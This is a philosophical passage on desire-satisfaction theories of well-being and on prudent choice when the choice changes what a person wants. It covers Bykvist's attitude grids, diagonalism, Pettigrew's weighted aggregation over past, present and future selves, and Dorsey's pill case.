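In Bykvist's first example, a philosopher can take a teaching job in Oxford or move to Sweden and become a professional folk fiddler, and he will come to prefer whichever life he chooses. In the second, an unmarried woman is deciding whether to marry, and she will prefer whichever life she does not choose. If she marries, she will adopt perfectionist ideas about marriage, find that hers falls short of them, and prefer being single. If she stays single, her standards will be less exacting and she will prefer being married.

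If a person's preferences determine which life is better for her, the answer in both cases seems to depend on which life she ends up leading. This problem extends beyond pure desire theories to the view, held by some philosophers, that what is good for a person must be both worthwhile and something she endorses. If being married and being single are equally worthwhile, and her preference is supposed to break the tie, these philosophers also need to say which preference they mean.

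### The grid of attitudes

Bykvist represents these cases with a grid. Each row shows the attitudes the person would have while leading a particular life, and each column stands for a life she might be judging. A positive number means she favours the life, a negative number means she disfavours it, and zero means she is neutral. His numbers for a case like the marriage example are as follows.

| Life she leads | Attitude to being married | Attitude to being single |
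|---|---|---|
| Married | −2 | 0 |
| Single | 8 | 6 |

If she marries, she will dislike being married and feel neutral about the single life. If she stays single, she will like her life but think she would have liked marriage even more. Either way, she will prefer the life she isn't leading, whereas the philosopher would prefer the life he is leading.

The position of zero on this scale matters. Someone may want not to have a headache only in the sense that she prefers it to having one, and is neutral about not having one. If that kind of wanting made things good for her, she could improve her life just by acquiring and satisfying more such wants. Bykvist therefore says that things are good for a person when she *favours* them, which involves being drawn to them in her motives or feelings, or seeing them in a good light.

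For simplicity, he also assumes that the person keeps the same attitudes throughout any given life, that all the lives are equally long, and that the attitudes are towards each life as a whole. He assumes that we have already excluded any attitudes that are irrational or otherwise irrelevant to her welfare. So we can't blame any contradiction on a change of mind during a life or on irrational preferences.

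### How the contradiction arises

The argument uses two principles. Bykvist calls the first World-Bound Well-Being: a life is good for a person if and only if she would favour it while leading it. The second is Dominance: if she would prefer one life to another whichever of the two she led, then the life she prefers is better for her. If $u(w,v)$ is the attitude she would have in life $w$ towards life $v$, we can write them like this:

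$$\text{World-Bound Well-Being: } w \text{ is good for her if and only if } u(w,w) > 0$$

$$\text{Dominance: if } u(w,w) > u(w,v) \text{ and } u(v,w) > u(v,v), \text{ then } w \text{ is better for her than } v$$

World-Bound Well-Being requires a favourable attitude and its object to belong to the same life, much as the overlap requirement requires them to exist at the same time. It is a natural way to apply the idea that favouring something makes it good for a person. Someone who led a life that did not appeal to her would be alienated from it, even if she would have admired it had she led a different life.

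The argument for Dominance is that if preferences matter at all to which life is better, they should matter when they don't vary with the life led. The philosopher's case is hard because his preference would reverse. If someone would prefer the same life either way, there seems to be no conflict to resolve.

Bykvist's counterexample changes only the top row of the grid. He gives the numbers without a story, but we can still read them as being about marriage.

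| Life she leads | Attitude to being married | Attitude to being single |
|---|---|---|
| Married | 0 | −2 |
| Single | 8 | 6 |

If she marries, she will be lukewarm about her life but would hate to be single. If she stays single, she will be happy, though she will think marriage would have been better still. Neither attitude is very strange.

According to World-Bound Well-Being, marriage isn't good for her, since she would feel neutral about it if married, and the single life is good for her, since she would favour it if single. A life that isn't good for her can't be better for her than one that is, so marriage isn't better for her. But she would prefer marriage whichever life she led (0 to −2 if married, 8 to 6 if single), so Dominance implies that marriage is better for her, which is a contradiction.

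The proof uses only the order of the numbers within each row and whether she would favour the life she was leading. We could multiply the bottom row by a hundred without affecting the proof, so we can't avoid the contradiction by denying that it makes sense to compare how strongly she would feel in the two lives. We would have to give up one of the principles, reinterpret them, or deny that the attitudes in the grid are the ones that matter.

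### Would informed desires agree?

Perhaps the woman has such different attitudes in the two lives only because she is badly informed in at least one of them. The economist John Harsanyi held that the attitudes that count are those a person would have if she knew all the relevant empirical facts and reasoned well. If the woman's ideal attitudes to each life were the same whichever one she led, the contradiction would disappear.

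Bykvist doubts that a person's informed preferences would be the same whichever life she led, much as Heathwood doubted that informed desires stay the same over time. What someone would want if she were fully informed depends on her psychology, and some choices drastically change a person's character and outlook. The philosopher and the fiddler might know all the same facts about seminars and polska tunes but still be moved by different ones.

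A better version of the reply is that the single woman should also know how her attitudes would change. If she learned that marriage would leave her lukewarm, she might stop seeing the point of it. If her attitude to marriage then fell from 8 to below 6, she would no longer prefer marriage in both lives, and Dominance wouldn't apply. Bykvist accepts this for desires conditional on their own persistence, but not for ideals, such as a belief that marriage is sacred.

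One could also guarantee agreement by definition, for example by saying that ideal desires are those of someone who knows what is objectively desirable and cares about nothing else. Bykvist objects that desires would then be an "idle wheel", because the theory would really be about what is objectively desirable. Such desires couldn't break ties between equally desirable lives either, since someone who had them would be indifferent.

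### Keeping Dominance

Many economists would keep Dominance and reject World-Bound Well-Being. On their view, we should ask only which of two lives is better for someone, not whether a life is good for her in absolute terms. But suppose that if someone joined the army, she would detest both a life in the army and a life in the church, at −20 each, and if she joined the church, she would love both, at 20 each. Either way, she would be indifferent between the two. So if only comparative attitudes matter, the lives are equally good for her. This is very hard to believe, since she would hate the army life while leading it and love the church life while leading it.

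Dominance also causes trouble by itself when there are three lives to compare. Suppose a woman can be a doctor, a farmer or a sailor, and would rank the three like this:

| Life she leads | Her ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| Doctor | Sailor, doctor, farmer |
| Farmer | Doctor, farmer, sailor |
| Sailor | Farmer, sailor, doctor |

Whether she became a doctor or a farmer, she would prefer being a doctor to being a farmer, so Dominance implies that being a doctor is better for her. By the same reasoning, being a farmer is better for her than being a sailor, and being a sailor is better for her than being a doctor. Each ranking is coherent, but the three lives form a circle in which each is worse for her than another.

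A defender could avoid the circle by weakening Dominance, so that one life is better for a person than another only if she would prefer it in *every* life open to her. If she were a sailor, this woman would rather be a farmer than a doctor, so we could no longer say that being a doctor is better for her than being a farmer. But the woman deciding whether to marry has only two lives open to her, and she would prefer marriage in both, so the weaker principle still contradicts World-Bound Well-Being.

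One could also defend Dominance by appealing to regret. If she stays single, the woman will go through life wishing she had married, and perhaps preventing this matters more than giving her a life she likes. On a simple version of this idea, which Bykvist considers, the value of a life is her attitude to it minus the gap between it and the life she would rank highest. The single life is then worth 6 − 2 = 4. Marriage is worth 0, since her attitude to it would be 0 and she would have nothing to regret, so the single life is still better. Regret would have to count more than three times as much for marriage to be better, and a life she likes would then have negative value.

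Bykvist also objects that subtracting the regret would count it twice, because the woman's attitude is to her whole life, including any regrets. This seems right if 6 is how she feels about being single while wishing she had married. The objection doesn't apply to someone whose attitude ignores her regrets, but that attitude would not be to her life as a whole.

Desire satisfactionists who count frustration as bad have to distinguish finding a life attractive from having a desire that is frustrated when one doesn't lead it. A more tempting argument for putting marriage first overlooks this distinction. If she is single, the argument goes, she has a satisfied desire of strength 6 and, it seems, a frustrated desire of strength 8, which leaves her at −2. Bykvist objects that someone who leads her favourite of many attractive lives would then have a great many frustrated desires. If she favours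 ten lives, her own at strength 10 and the others at strength 9, her total is 10 − 81 = −71. She can't be that badly off just because she would also have enjoyed nine other lives.

So it is better to give up Dominance, and many desire satisfactionists would lose little by doing so. Heathwood's theory adds up a person's satisfactions and subtracts her frustrations within each life, then compares the totals. It doesn't imply that whichever life she prefers as a whole must have the higher total. Bykvist's argument refutes a theory that adds the assumption, common among economists, that one life is better than another exactly when she prefers it. It doesn't show that every desire-satisfaction account is inconsistent.

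### Judging all the lives from one standpoint

One could also keep both principles in some form by specifying which attitudes each claim is relative to. Relative to the attitudes she would have if married, neither life is good for the woman, but marriage is better. Relative to those she would have if single, both lives are good for her, and marriage is again better. These claims are consistent, but we can't conclude from them whether marriage would be good for her, only how it rates relative to each set of attitudes. Bykvist reasonably treats this as a last resort.

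Using only her *actual* attitudes would give a single answer. If she is in fact single, we judge both lives by the bottom row, and if she is in fact married, by the top one. But then the philosopher's life in Oxford is better for him only if he goes to Oxford. In the original marriage example, the single woman would be better off married according to her actual attitudes, yet if she did marry, the single life would become the better one. A life can't be better for someone if it would not be better for her to lead it. This approach also makes it hard to deliberate, since she would need to know what she was going to choose before working out which choice was better.

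Judging every life she might have led by her actual attitudes would stop the answer from shifting, but it would ignore the person she would have been in a life where her character was completely different. The proposal also cannot be used to assess the life of a child whom a couple might have had but didn't, because that child has no actual attitudes.

Another option is to add up how strongly she would favour each life across all the lives she could lead. For the woman in the contradiction, marriage scores 0 + 8 = 8 and the single life scores −2 + 6 = 4. This method is consistent, but it lets the preferences she would have in lives she will never lead change the result. Suppose someone would feel neutral about living in town and would favour living in the country at strength 20, whichever of the two she chose. The country wins by 40 to 0. If she could also go to sea, where she would come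 to favour the town at strength 50 and the country at only 5, the town wins by 50 to 45. It is hard to see why she should live in town because of what she would have thought at sea.

### The object of a desire or its satisfaction

Some philosophers think we should first settle what is good for a person when she gets what she wants. If Ronnie wants to dance and does, the good thing might be his dancing, or the combination of his wanting to dance and his dancing. Rabinowicz and Österberg (1996), in *Value Based on Preferences*, discuss these options as ways to understand utilitarianism. Rabinowicz defends the object version, on which the thing wanted is valuable, and Österberg defends the satisfaction version, on which the satisfaction of the desire is valuable.

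Van Weelden (2018), in *On Two Interpretations of the Desire-Satisfaction Theory of Prudential Value*, prefers the object version because it fits Ronnie's outlook. Dancing appeals to him, not a complicated state of affairs that includes his own desire. On the object version, the desire explains why dancing is good for him without being part of what is good. Van Weelden grants that the two versions may always imply the same level of welfare for everyone.

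Whether the object and satisfaction versions disagree about possible lives depends on which desires count. Van Roojen (1996) explains that Rabinowicz and Österberg tie the object version to actual preferences, so things we actually want have value even in circumstances where nobody would want them. If the woman is in fact single, marriage would therefore be good for her even though she would be lukewarm about it. On the satisfaction version, something is good for a person only if the attitude and its object occur in the same life. The woman wouldn't favour her life if she were married, so marriage wouldn't be good for her, as World-Bound Well-Being implies.

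But the satisfaction version doesn't remove the contradiction by itself. She would prefer marriage whichever life she led, so marrying would satisfy her preference and staying single would frustrate it. Marriage is better for her if the theory counts satisfied preferences, but the single life is better if it counts satisfied favourings. One still has to choose between comparative attitudes (preferences) and non-comparative ones (favourings). Bykvist states his argument in terms of objects, but he notes that his own solution would work equally well in terms of satisfactions.

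The object version does not have to rely on actual preferences either. Van Roojen points out that if people had wanted different things, a benevolent person would have wanted those things for them. Someone who accepts this can say that being single is good for the woman, rather than the combination of being single and favouring it, and still hold that it is good for her only because she would favour it while single. So whether the object or the satisfaction is good for her matters less here than which life's attitudes we use.

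### How she would feel about the life while leading it

Bykvist's own solution is to use a different row for each life. To find out how good marriage would be for the woman, we ask how she would feel about being married if she were married. To find out how good the single life would be, we ask how she would feel about being single if she were single. Then we compare the answers:

$$w \text{ is better for her than } v \text{ if and only if } u(w,w) > u(v,v)$$

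The numbers to compare are on the diagonal of the grid, from top left to bottom right. They are 0 for marriage and 6 for the single life in the example that produced the contradiction, and −2 and 6 in the original marriage example. The single life is therefore better in both examples, whichever life she goes on to choose.

This view keeps World-Bound Well-Being and rejects Dominance. It also conflicts with a weaker principle, that one life can be better for a person than another only if she would prefer it in at least one of them. The woman would be better off single, but she wouldn't think so in either life. When she is happily single and wishes she had married, she is mistaken about her own good.

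A theory that people like for its respect for each person's point of view can still say this, because her mistake is about a life she isn't leading. She likes the idea of marriage, but if she had married, she wouldn't have liked the marriage much. We often think people are wrong in this way about the jobs they didn't take, and we can say so without invoking any standard of value beyond their own attitudes. The case of the army and the church also shows that the weaker principle is false, since someone who would love the church and hate the army is surely better off in the church, even though she would be indifferent between them whichever she joined.

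In the cases of the haircutting machine and the book, Bykvist's view depends on how the person would feel about her life afterwards rather than on whether her desire survives. The novelist may no longer want to finish anything, but she can still favour a life in which she wrote the book. The buyer's attitude to her life is presumably much the same with or without the machine. However, applying the view to these cases goes beyond Bykvist's grid, which assumes that a person's attitudes stay fixed throughout each life. Both women change their minds within a single life, and Bykvist says his solution doesn't settle conflicts between attitudes at different times.

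### Periods of one life

In *Wellbeing and Changing Attitudes Across Time*, Bykvist (2022) takes up those conflicts by letting the rows and columns stand for periods of a single life. Suppose someone has an adventurous youth, which she favours at strength 4 when young, and a quiet old age, which she favours at strength 2 when old. At each age, she favours the period she is in over the other. Bykvist again compares only the numbers on the diagonal, 4 and 2, so her youth is the better time for her. He calls this constraint "diagonalism", and it is very close to the overlap requirement. Another advantage is that she needn't be able to imagine old age when she is young, or remember her youth when she is old.

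Bykvist uses the constraint to argue for the satisfaction version. Suppose a man disfavours his youth at −2 while young and favours his old age at 4 while old. When young he also dreads old age at −4, and when old he looks back on his youth with favour at 2. On Bykvist's reading, the object version scores a period by adding up all the man's attitudes to it, whenever he has them. Youth then scores −2 + 2 = 0 and old age scores −4 + 4 = 0, which implies that his life never improved. But he disliked his life at first and liked it later, which certainly looks like an improvement.

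In *Diachronic or Counterfactual?*, Moreno (2025) replies that the sums answer two different questions. If a woman owns a watch and a ring all her life, and likes the watch when young and the ring when old, we can ask how well off she is when young, which depends on her attitudes to both objects at that age. We can also ask how good the ring is for her, which depends on her attitudes to it at every age. Both questions apply to a period of life, since people have attitudes during it and towards it. In Bykvist's example, the two periods may be equally good *for* the man even though he is better *off* in old age.

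Moreno also suspects that diagonalism seems plausible because we confuse two kinds of attitude. A young woman who loves grapes may think that having them would be good, but she means having them now and doesn't care whether she has them at eighty. Her older self can then decide about grapes without conflict. If the young woman does care what happens when she is eighty, it seems arbitrary to ignore that concern when judging how well her life is going now.

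This objection is fairly strong against diagonalism about times, because both periods really happen, and a person during one can care how the other goes. It is much weaker against Bykvist's view of possible lives. The single woman may wish she were married, but there is no marriage that is going well or badly. Her wish can affect her only by changing how she feels about the life she has, and the diagonal already includes that.

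Bykvist does give some weight to attitudes to other times. He describes someone who finishes a great work and falls into a coma just before it is published. Publication can't make the time in the coma good for her, but Bykvist thinks it makes her life as a whole better, as a benefit that belongs either to no time or to the two times together. The same could be true of the novelist who stops caring when she finishes her book, and of the buyer, whose machine did arrive as she had wanted. Bykvist doesn't say how much such a benefit is worth, but he suggests its value may depend on how long the person had the attitude and where it came from. The buyer's desire lasted a week and came from infomercials, so it would probably count for much less.

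### Comparing one possible self with another

In the two marriage examples, the numbers on the diagonal are easy to compare because the woman would favour the single life and wouldn't favour marriage. The comparison is harder when someone would favour both lives. Suppose the philosopher would favour his life at strength 7 in Oxford and at strength 8 in Sweden. On Bykvist's view he is better off in Sweden, but only if it makes sense to say that he would like his life more as a fiddler there than as a philosopher in Oxford.

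Bykvist points out that we make such comparisons all the time, even between different people, as when we say that Jane loves John more than Jake loves Kath. He suggests that to favour something is to prefer it to something one is neutral about, so how strongly one favours it is how much one prefers it. We would then compare how much the fiddler prefers fiddling to something he is neutral about with how much the philosopher prefers philosophy to something *he* is neutral about.

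This reply shows that economists have the same problem if they want to compare the strength of preferences across a person's possible selves, but it doesn't explain how to make the comparison. The philosopher and the fiddler may be neutral about different things, and we don't yet have a common unit for measuring how strongly each prefers his own life to those things. Without one, Bykvist's view can still rank a life someone favours above one she is neutral about, and both above one she disfavours. But it can't rank two lives that she would favour, and people facing a serious choice often have several such lives to choose from.

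Voorhoeve, in *Preference Change and Interpersonal Comparisons of Welfare*, considers a more definite method. Paul is a struggling artist who could go to business school, come to care about what bankers care about, and succeed. For each set of preferences he might have, we assign 1 to the best possible combination of circumstances and preferences and 0 to the worst, and use gambles to place the rest. As an artist, Paul thinks the best outcome is to be a successful artist who still loves art, and the worst is to be a struggling artist with a banker's preferences. He is indifferent between his present life and a gamble with an 80 per cent chance of the best outcome and a 20 per cent chance of the worst, so his present life has a value of 0.8.

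Being a successful banker with a banker's preferences would have a value of 0.3 for Paul the artist but 1 for Paul the banker. If we judge each life by the preferences he would have in it, as Bykvist recommends, going to business school raises his welfare from 0.8 to 1.

This comparison is possible because the scale sets the same distance between best and worst outcomes for every possible Paul. If the artist cared passionately about everything and the banker were mild about everything, the banker's best outcome would still get a 1, like the artist's. The scale also has no neutral point, because even a wretched outcome gets at least 0, so it can't show whether Paul would favour his life or merely dislike it less than the alternatives. To do what Bykvist requires, it would need a neutral point and a better justification for its units.

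Voorhoeve objects to judging each life from within for a different reason. People care about what they will want as well as about getting it. Paul the artist doesn't want to become someone who is indifferent to art, however contented that person would be. If we measure his welfare only by the preferences he ends up with, then helping him keep his love of art doesn't benefit him unless it leads to more satisfaction later. Voorhoeve thinks this neglects a central part of being committed to a cause or loving a friend, which is wanting to go on caring.

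Some changes of taste don't raise this difficulty. Voorhoeve imagines a hedonist who expects to want fish on her birthday but turns out to want steak. She has always ranked outcomes, including which tastes she has, by the pleasure they would give her, so she can judge both dinners by a standard that hasn't changed. Paul has no such standard, because business school would also change what he thinks of having an artist's or a banker's preferences.

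Judging everything by Paul's present preferences would respect his wish to remain an artist, but it would also judge his life as a banker by values he no longer holds. Weighting each set of preferences by how long Paul has it doesn't work well either. If he spent thirty years as an artist and ten as a banker, evening classes that brought back his love of art could improve his welfare on this measure, even if he saw no value in them. Voorhoeve concludes that we should consider a list of goods that people with different values can recognise, such as health, leisure, friendship and the means to develop one's own aims.

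His argument is about a public standard of welfare for settling questions of justice, which should stay as close as possible to each person's own view of her good. A theory of welfare can more easily accept that someone is wrong about which life would be better for her. Bykvist could say that Paul the artist is wrong about banking in the same way as the single woman is wrong about marriage. But an important difference is that Paul already loves art when he chooses, and he will have loved it for years whether he goes to art school or business school. The grid gives him one fixed set of attitudes for each life, so it leaves out the attitudes that both lives share until he chooses.

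## Choosing when the choice changes what one wants

Paul the artist could accept that he would be better off as a banker and still wonder whether he has any reason to apply to business school. A theory of welfare can rank the lives open to him, but he has to choose now, while he still loves art. Philosophers call choosing well for oneself *prudence*. In *Prudence*, Bricker (1980) describes a prudent life as one in which a person always acts to best coordinate and satisfy his past, present and future desires. It is hard to know how to do this when his future desires depend on what he does now.

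Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, says he struggled for over a decade with one such choice, whether to adopt a child. He didn't like the idea of having less time for his friends, but he had watched some of them become parents and come to value time with their children more. In one of his examples, a woman called Cheragh has been planning a great novel for five years. If she writes it, her literary standards will rise. The book would meet her current standards but not the higher ones, so she will wish she hadn't written it. If she doesn't write it, her standards will stay the same, and she will wish she had written it.

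Her situation resembles the original marriage example. Pettigrew gives no numbers for Cheragh, but suppose her attitudes are these:

| What she does | Attitude to having written the book | Attitude to not having written it |
|---|---|---|
| Writes | 2 | 5 |
| Doesn't write | 8 | 4 |

The bottom row also gives her present attitudes, since not writing leaves her standards where they are.

### Normative invariance

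Cheragh will have to live with the result, but a rule that she should do whatever she will in fact turn out to prefer makes writing the book right only if she doesn't write it. If she writes it, she will prefer not having written it, by 5 to 2, so under the rule she shouldn't have written it. If she doesn't write it, she will prefer having written it, by 8 to 4, so she should have.

The rule violates *normative invariance*, the demand that whether an act is right, wrong or obligatory should not depend on whether anyone performs it. If Cheragh ought to write the book, then writing it must still be right if she writes it, and not writing it must still be wrong if she doesn't. *Counterfactualism Handout* explains the demand's appeal by saying that a "real prohibition wouldn't vanish as soon as it was violated". The handout extends the demand to desires. It would be absurd, for example, if a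 monk ought to want to be rid of his desire for food, but only as long as he didn't want to be rid of it.

In another of Pettigrew's examples, normative invariance fails in the opposite direction. Deborah has a virus, and if she conceives now, her child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at around forty. If she waits three months, there will be no risk. At present she much prefers to wait. But if she conceives now, she will probably come to love that child so much that she would rather have had him than any other. If she should do whatever she will turn out to prefer, then each option is right if she chooses it. Obviously she should wait. The child's interests explain much of this, but it is also hard to believe that Deborah could make either choice right for herself just by making it.

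Bykvist (2007), in *Violations of Normative Invariance*, argues that it is not paradoxical in itself for an act's status to depend on whether someone performs it, and that we shouldn't reject a theory just because it implies this. He seems right that it involves no contradiction. If Cheragh doesn't write the book, it is true that she should have, and if she does, it is true that she shouldn't have. She can't both write it and not write it, so the two claims are never true together. The handout lists Bykvist among several philosophers who doubt that consequentialism guarantees normative invariance. If they are right, insisting on invariance could rule out much more than a rule about preferences.

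The more serious problem is practical. Cheragh can't follow the rule, because whatever she does will turn out to have been wrong, and Deborah can't break it. So both have good reason to look for a rule that gives the same answer whichever option they choose.

### Judging by present preferences

The simplest such rule is to do what one now prefers. Cheragh's current preference for having written the book has a strength of 8, compared with 4 for not having written it, so she should write it. She already has these preferences when she chooses, so the answer doesn't depend on what she does.

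This rule doesn't always favour staying as one is. Pettigrew describes Giang, who values seriousness in everything and regards joking with friends as a waste of time. But Giang would like to value frivolity a little more, as his friend Gail does, and he is sure that spending time with her would bring this about. If his present preferences include preferences about what to value, the rule can favour seeing more of Gail. For the same reason, it can take account of Paul's wish to keep loving art.

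But the rule has strange results when a person's tastes will change whatever she does. Suppose Erik's pension scheme offers him a free trip to a white-knuckle theme park when he is ninety if he pays in an extra £50 this month. He would love such a trip now but probably won't at ninety. If only his present taste for rollercoasters counts, and it is strong enough, he should pay. One could reply that Erik wants the trip only if he will still want it when he takes it, so his present desire gives him no reason to book a trip he will no longer want.

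That reply is plausible for theme parks, but it doesn't apply to every pension case. Fernando can make a binding commitment to give 10 per cent of his pension payments to effective charities after he retires. He wants to, although he knows that by then he will prefer to give the money to his children. His desire clearly isn't conditional on his still having it, since he would have little use for a binding commitment if he expected the desire to last. Here it seems more reasonable to go by his present preferences. However, Fernando's reason for signing is probably moral, and it isn't obvious that signing is good for *him*, so his case gives little support to the rule as an account of prudence.

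### Judging each life by the person who leads it

In *Prudence for changing selves*, Bykvist (2006) turns his way of ranking lives into a rule of choice. Cheragh's attitude toward having written the book would have strength 2 if she wrote it, and her attitude toward not having written it would have strength 4 if she didn't, so she should not write it. She will then wish, with strength 8, that she had written it, but on Bykvist's view, what she prudentially ought to do doesn't depend on how she would feel about a life she didn't lead. The 2 and the 4 are the same whichever option she takes, so the rule also satisfies normative invariance in her case.

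One might object that the only thing wrong with the novel is that Cheragh will have become a better judge of novels. Bykvist's rule counts this improvement against writing it, just as it would count a lasting bad mood. He could answer that his rule concerns only prudence, and that a great novel may be worth writing even if its author ends up less happy with her life. This answer is fair, but it won't satisfy anyone who thinks better judgement is part of what makes Cheragh's own life go well.

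A different worry is that the rule gives no weight to what a person values at the time she chooses. Aneri, another of Pettigrew's characters, can train as a police officer or work as a conservation officer. She values conformity slightly more than self-direction. The conservation job would suit her present values well, and police work would frustrate her. But people's values tend to adapt to their jobs, and as a police officer she would probably come to value conformity more. Suppose police work would then suit her new values at 7, while conservation suits her present ones at 6. According to Bykvist's rule, she should join the police, even if her present attitude to police work is only 2 and she would be giving up her present values for a gain of 1.

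Aneri's approval of the job may also seem suspicious because the job itself would produce it. Pettigrew considers a similar problem in later work on nudges, which steer people's choices without forcing them. On one test, a nudge is legitimate if the person judges it so. L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein pointed out that someone nudged into an experience that changes her values may approve afterwards only because of that change. This is a good objection to using later approval as *evidence* that a nudge was legitimate. It is weaker against Bykvist, because on his view Aneri's approval isn't evidence of some further fact about her welfare, so its origin matters less.

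### Combining the preferences of past, present and future selves

Pettigrew prefers a compromise, proposing in *Choosing for Changing Selves I* that someone in this position treat herself as a corporate entity, an aggregate of selves with different values. Cheragh would then decide as if for a group made up of herself at different times.

To do this, she divides the ways things might turn out into states. A state $s$ specifies what the world is like and also what she values at each of the times from 1 to $n$. Let $U_{s,i}(a)$ be how much she values, at time $i$ in state $s$, the outcome of doing $a$ in that state. The combined utility of $a$ in $s$ is a weighted average:

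$$U_G(a,s) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \alpha_{s,i}\,U_{s,i}(a)$$

The weights $\alpha_{s,i}$ lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1 in each state. Since Cheragh may not know which state she is in, she then takes an average over the states:

$$V(a) = \sum_{s} P_a(s)\,U_G(a,s)$$

Here $P_a(s)$ is how likely she now thinks $s$ is, supposing she does $a$. She should choose the act with the highest $V$.

The formula combines values from different times but uses only her present beliefs. Pettigrew argues that everyone aims at the truth in forming beliefs, so members of a group have no grounds for complaint if the person deciding for them relies on her own best estimate, informed by what she knows of their beliefs. But they do have grounds for complaint if she considers only her own values.

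Suppose Cheragh gives weight 0.2 to her past self, 0.3 to her present self and 0.5 to her future self, and that her past standards were the same as her present ones. If writing is certain to raise her standards, its value is

$$(0.2 \times 8) + (0.3 \times 8) + (0.5 \times 2) = 5$$

Not writing is worth 4, because all three selves would value it at 4. So she should write the book. If she thinks her standards have only a 75 per cent chance of rising, and that otherwise she would still value the finished book at 8, writing is worth (0.75 × 5) + (0.25 × 8) = 5.75.

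If we again treat the change as certain and let $\alpha$ be the weight given to Cheragh's future self, writing the book is worth 8 − 6$\alpha$. The answer matches the rule of present preferences when $\alpha$ is 0 and Bykvist's rule when $\alpha$ is 1. Cheragh should write the book if $\alpha$ is below two-thirds.

| Rule | Writing | Not writing | What she should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present preferences | 8 | 4 | Write |
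| Bykvist's rule | 2 | 4 | Not write |
| Pettigrew's rule, future weight 0.5 | 5 | 4 | Write |
| Pettigrew's rule, future weight 0.8 | 3.2 | 4 | Not write |

Pettigrew's rule gives no weight to how Cheragh, after writing the book, would feel about not having written it. Her later self with higher standards counts only in assessing the outcome in which that self exists. This avoids the problem with adding up a person's attitudes across all her possible lives. But Pettigrew, like Bykvist, has to compare how strongly different possible selves feel.

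### Where the weights come from

The formula doesn't determine the weights, and Cheragh's decision depends on them. Pettigrew devotes the second half of his book to setting them.

If we weight Cheragh's selves equally, which may seem fairest, whether she should write depends on how many selves she has. If she has a past, a present and a future self, writing is worth (8 + 8 + 2) ÷ 3 = 6, and she should write. If instead she has one self for each year, with five behind her, one now and forty ahead, the same facts about her life make writing worth (6 × 8 + 40 × 2) ÷ 46, or about 2.8, and she shouldn't.

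Cheragh could instead give less weight to selves who are less like her present self. Parfit defended discounting the future on roughly these grounds, and Pettigrew discusses his defence. Since the weights can vary from state to state, a future self whose standards have changed could get less weight than one whose standards haven't. If the changed self gets a weight of 0.3, writing is worth 6.2. But then the more the book changes her, the less her later disappointment counts against writing it. This may be right if the change would make her virtually a different person, but it could also excuse her for ignoring consequences she will have to live with.

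Giving weight to past selves brings back Brandt's problem. Blandine wanted for years to play in a band, but she has recently lost this desire completely and is committed to studying particle physics. On the same day, some friends ask her to join their new band and a university offers her a place. If her past selves have any weight, her old desire counts in favour of the band, and if they have enough weight, she should turn down the university, much as Ellie's friends would have to book the rock band. Pettigrew could avoid this by giving past selves no weight, but he would then need to justify treating them differently from future selves, who don't exist yet.

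Some desire satisfactionists can take their weights from their view about timing. Under the overlap requirement, Cheragh can benefit from having written the book only once she has written it. If prudence is just maximising her benefits, her future attitudes should get all the weight, which gives the same answer as Bykvist's rule. On the time-of-desire view, her past and present desires count too. Either way, a separate set of weights seems unnecessary. Pettigrew's rule is more useful to someone who thinks Cheragh's present commitment to the novel gives her a reason to write it even if writing it wouldn't benefit her.

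It is also unclear where the weights should come from. If Cheragh's present self may choose them, she can give herself all the weight, and once again only her present preferences count. If the weights are correct independently of what she wants at any time, what she ought to do depends partly on a standard that none of her selves need care about. People attracted to desire theories because those theories leave a person's good up to her may not like this.

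Even with the weights fixed, the result can depend on how finely we describe the states. In Pettigrew's example, Maura and Noni are deciding whether to stay at home, which they both value at 0, or see a film called *Washington*, which is either a biopic of the president or a political drama. Maura would value the biopic at 3 and the drama at −5, and Noni the reverse. Each is 75 per cent confident that the film is the kind she likes, so each values going at (0.75 × 3) + (0.25 × −5) = 1. If we average those two values, they should go. But if we first average their values for each kind of film, we get −1 for both kinds, so they should stay at home.

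The same thing can happen if Maura and Noni are one person at two times. Pettigrew accepts that his rule faces this problem but argues that he can solve it. A natural fix is to always use a description detailed enough to include everything the person cares about. This seems right in the cinema case, where going looks attractive only because at least one of them is wrong about the film. But Cheragh would have to work out a lot before she could apply this fix to the rest of her life.

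### Faith and the pill

The choice between these rules matters even when the options would leave a person equally well off. In a case Dorsey introduced in 2019, Faith is a highly regarded Air Force pilot who has long wanted to become an astronaut. She can take the final tests, or she can take a pill that permanently changes her desires so that she prefers being a pilot on Earth. *Hidden Desires* (Yu 2022) simplifies the case by assuming that Faith would pass the tests and that she currently has no desire to be an Air Force pilot. It also assumes that the pill would replace her desire to be an astronaut with an equally strong desire to be a pilot, which she already is.

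If both desires have strength 5, Faith gets a satisfied desire of strength 5 either way. So a desire satisfactionist who thinks prudence means maximising welfare seems committed to saying that Faith should be indifferent between the tests and the pill. Yet it seems clear that she should take the tests. Counting only informed desires doesn't help, because we can suppose the pill also changes what she would want if fully informed.

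Bykvist's rule gives a tie as well, since Faith would favour each life equally while leading it. Her present preferences favour the tests. On Pettigrew's rule, the tests are worth 5 and the pill is worth 5$\alpha$, so she should take the tests unless the rule gives all the weight to her future self. The time-of-desire view might also break the tie, because becoming an astronaut would satisfy a desire she has had for years. Dorsey holds that view, but he has suggested that past benefits may give a person no reason to act, so he can't easily use it to break the tie.

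Dorsey's solution is to separate a person's reasons from her amount of welfare. Her *welfare score* is how well off she is, given which of her desires are satisfied and how strong they are. Her *prudential ordering* at a time is a ranked list of the goods that would benefit her at that time if they obtained. On a desire theory, it ranks the things she wants by how much she wants them. Dorsey agrees that Faith's welfare score would be the same either way. But he thinks the strength of her prudential reasons depends on whether an act would get her things that are actually on her ordering, and on how high they are, rather than on her welfare score. Being an astronaut is on Faith's ordering and being a pilot isn't, so she has more reason to take the tests.

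According to Dorsey, taking the pill "simply grants the status of good to particular states of affairs"; it doesn't get her anything that was already good for her. He calls changing one's future preference ordering *aprudent*, meaning there are no prudential reasons for or against it.

Dorsey needs to count only what is on Faith's ordering when she chooses, or at least leave out changes that the choice itself would cause. If she takes the pill, being a pilot will actually be on her ordering later. If that were enough to give her a reason to take the pill, whether she had that reason would depend on whether she took it, and the account would violate normative invariance.

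### Reasons to change what one wants

Yu objects that people sometimes have prudential reasons to change their orderings. Suppose you have never eaten Burmese food and would rather have Japanese, but if you tried Burmese you would love it and come to want it much more. You seem to have some reason to try it. Or suppose you want to be a violinist but have no musical talent. As a violinist you would struggle to support yourself and have very low self-esteem, whereas as an engineer you would be happy and fairly well off. Again, you seem to have some reason to replace your desire to be a violinist with a desire to be an engineer.

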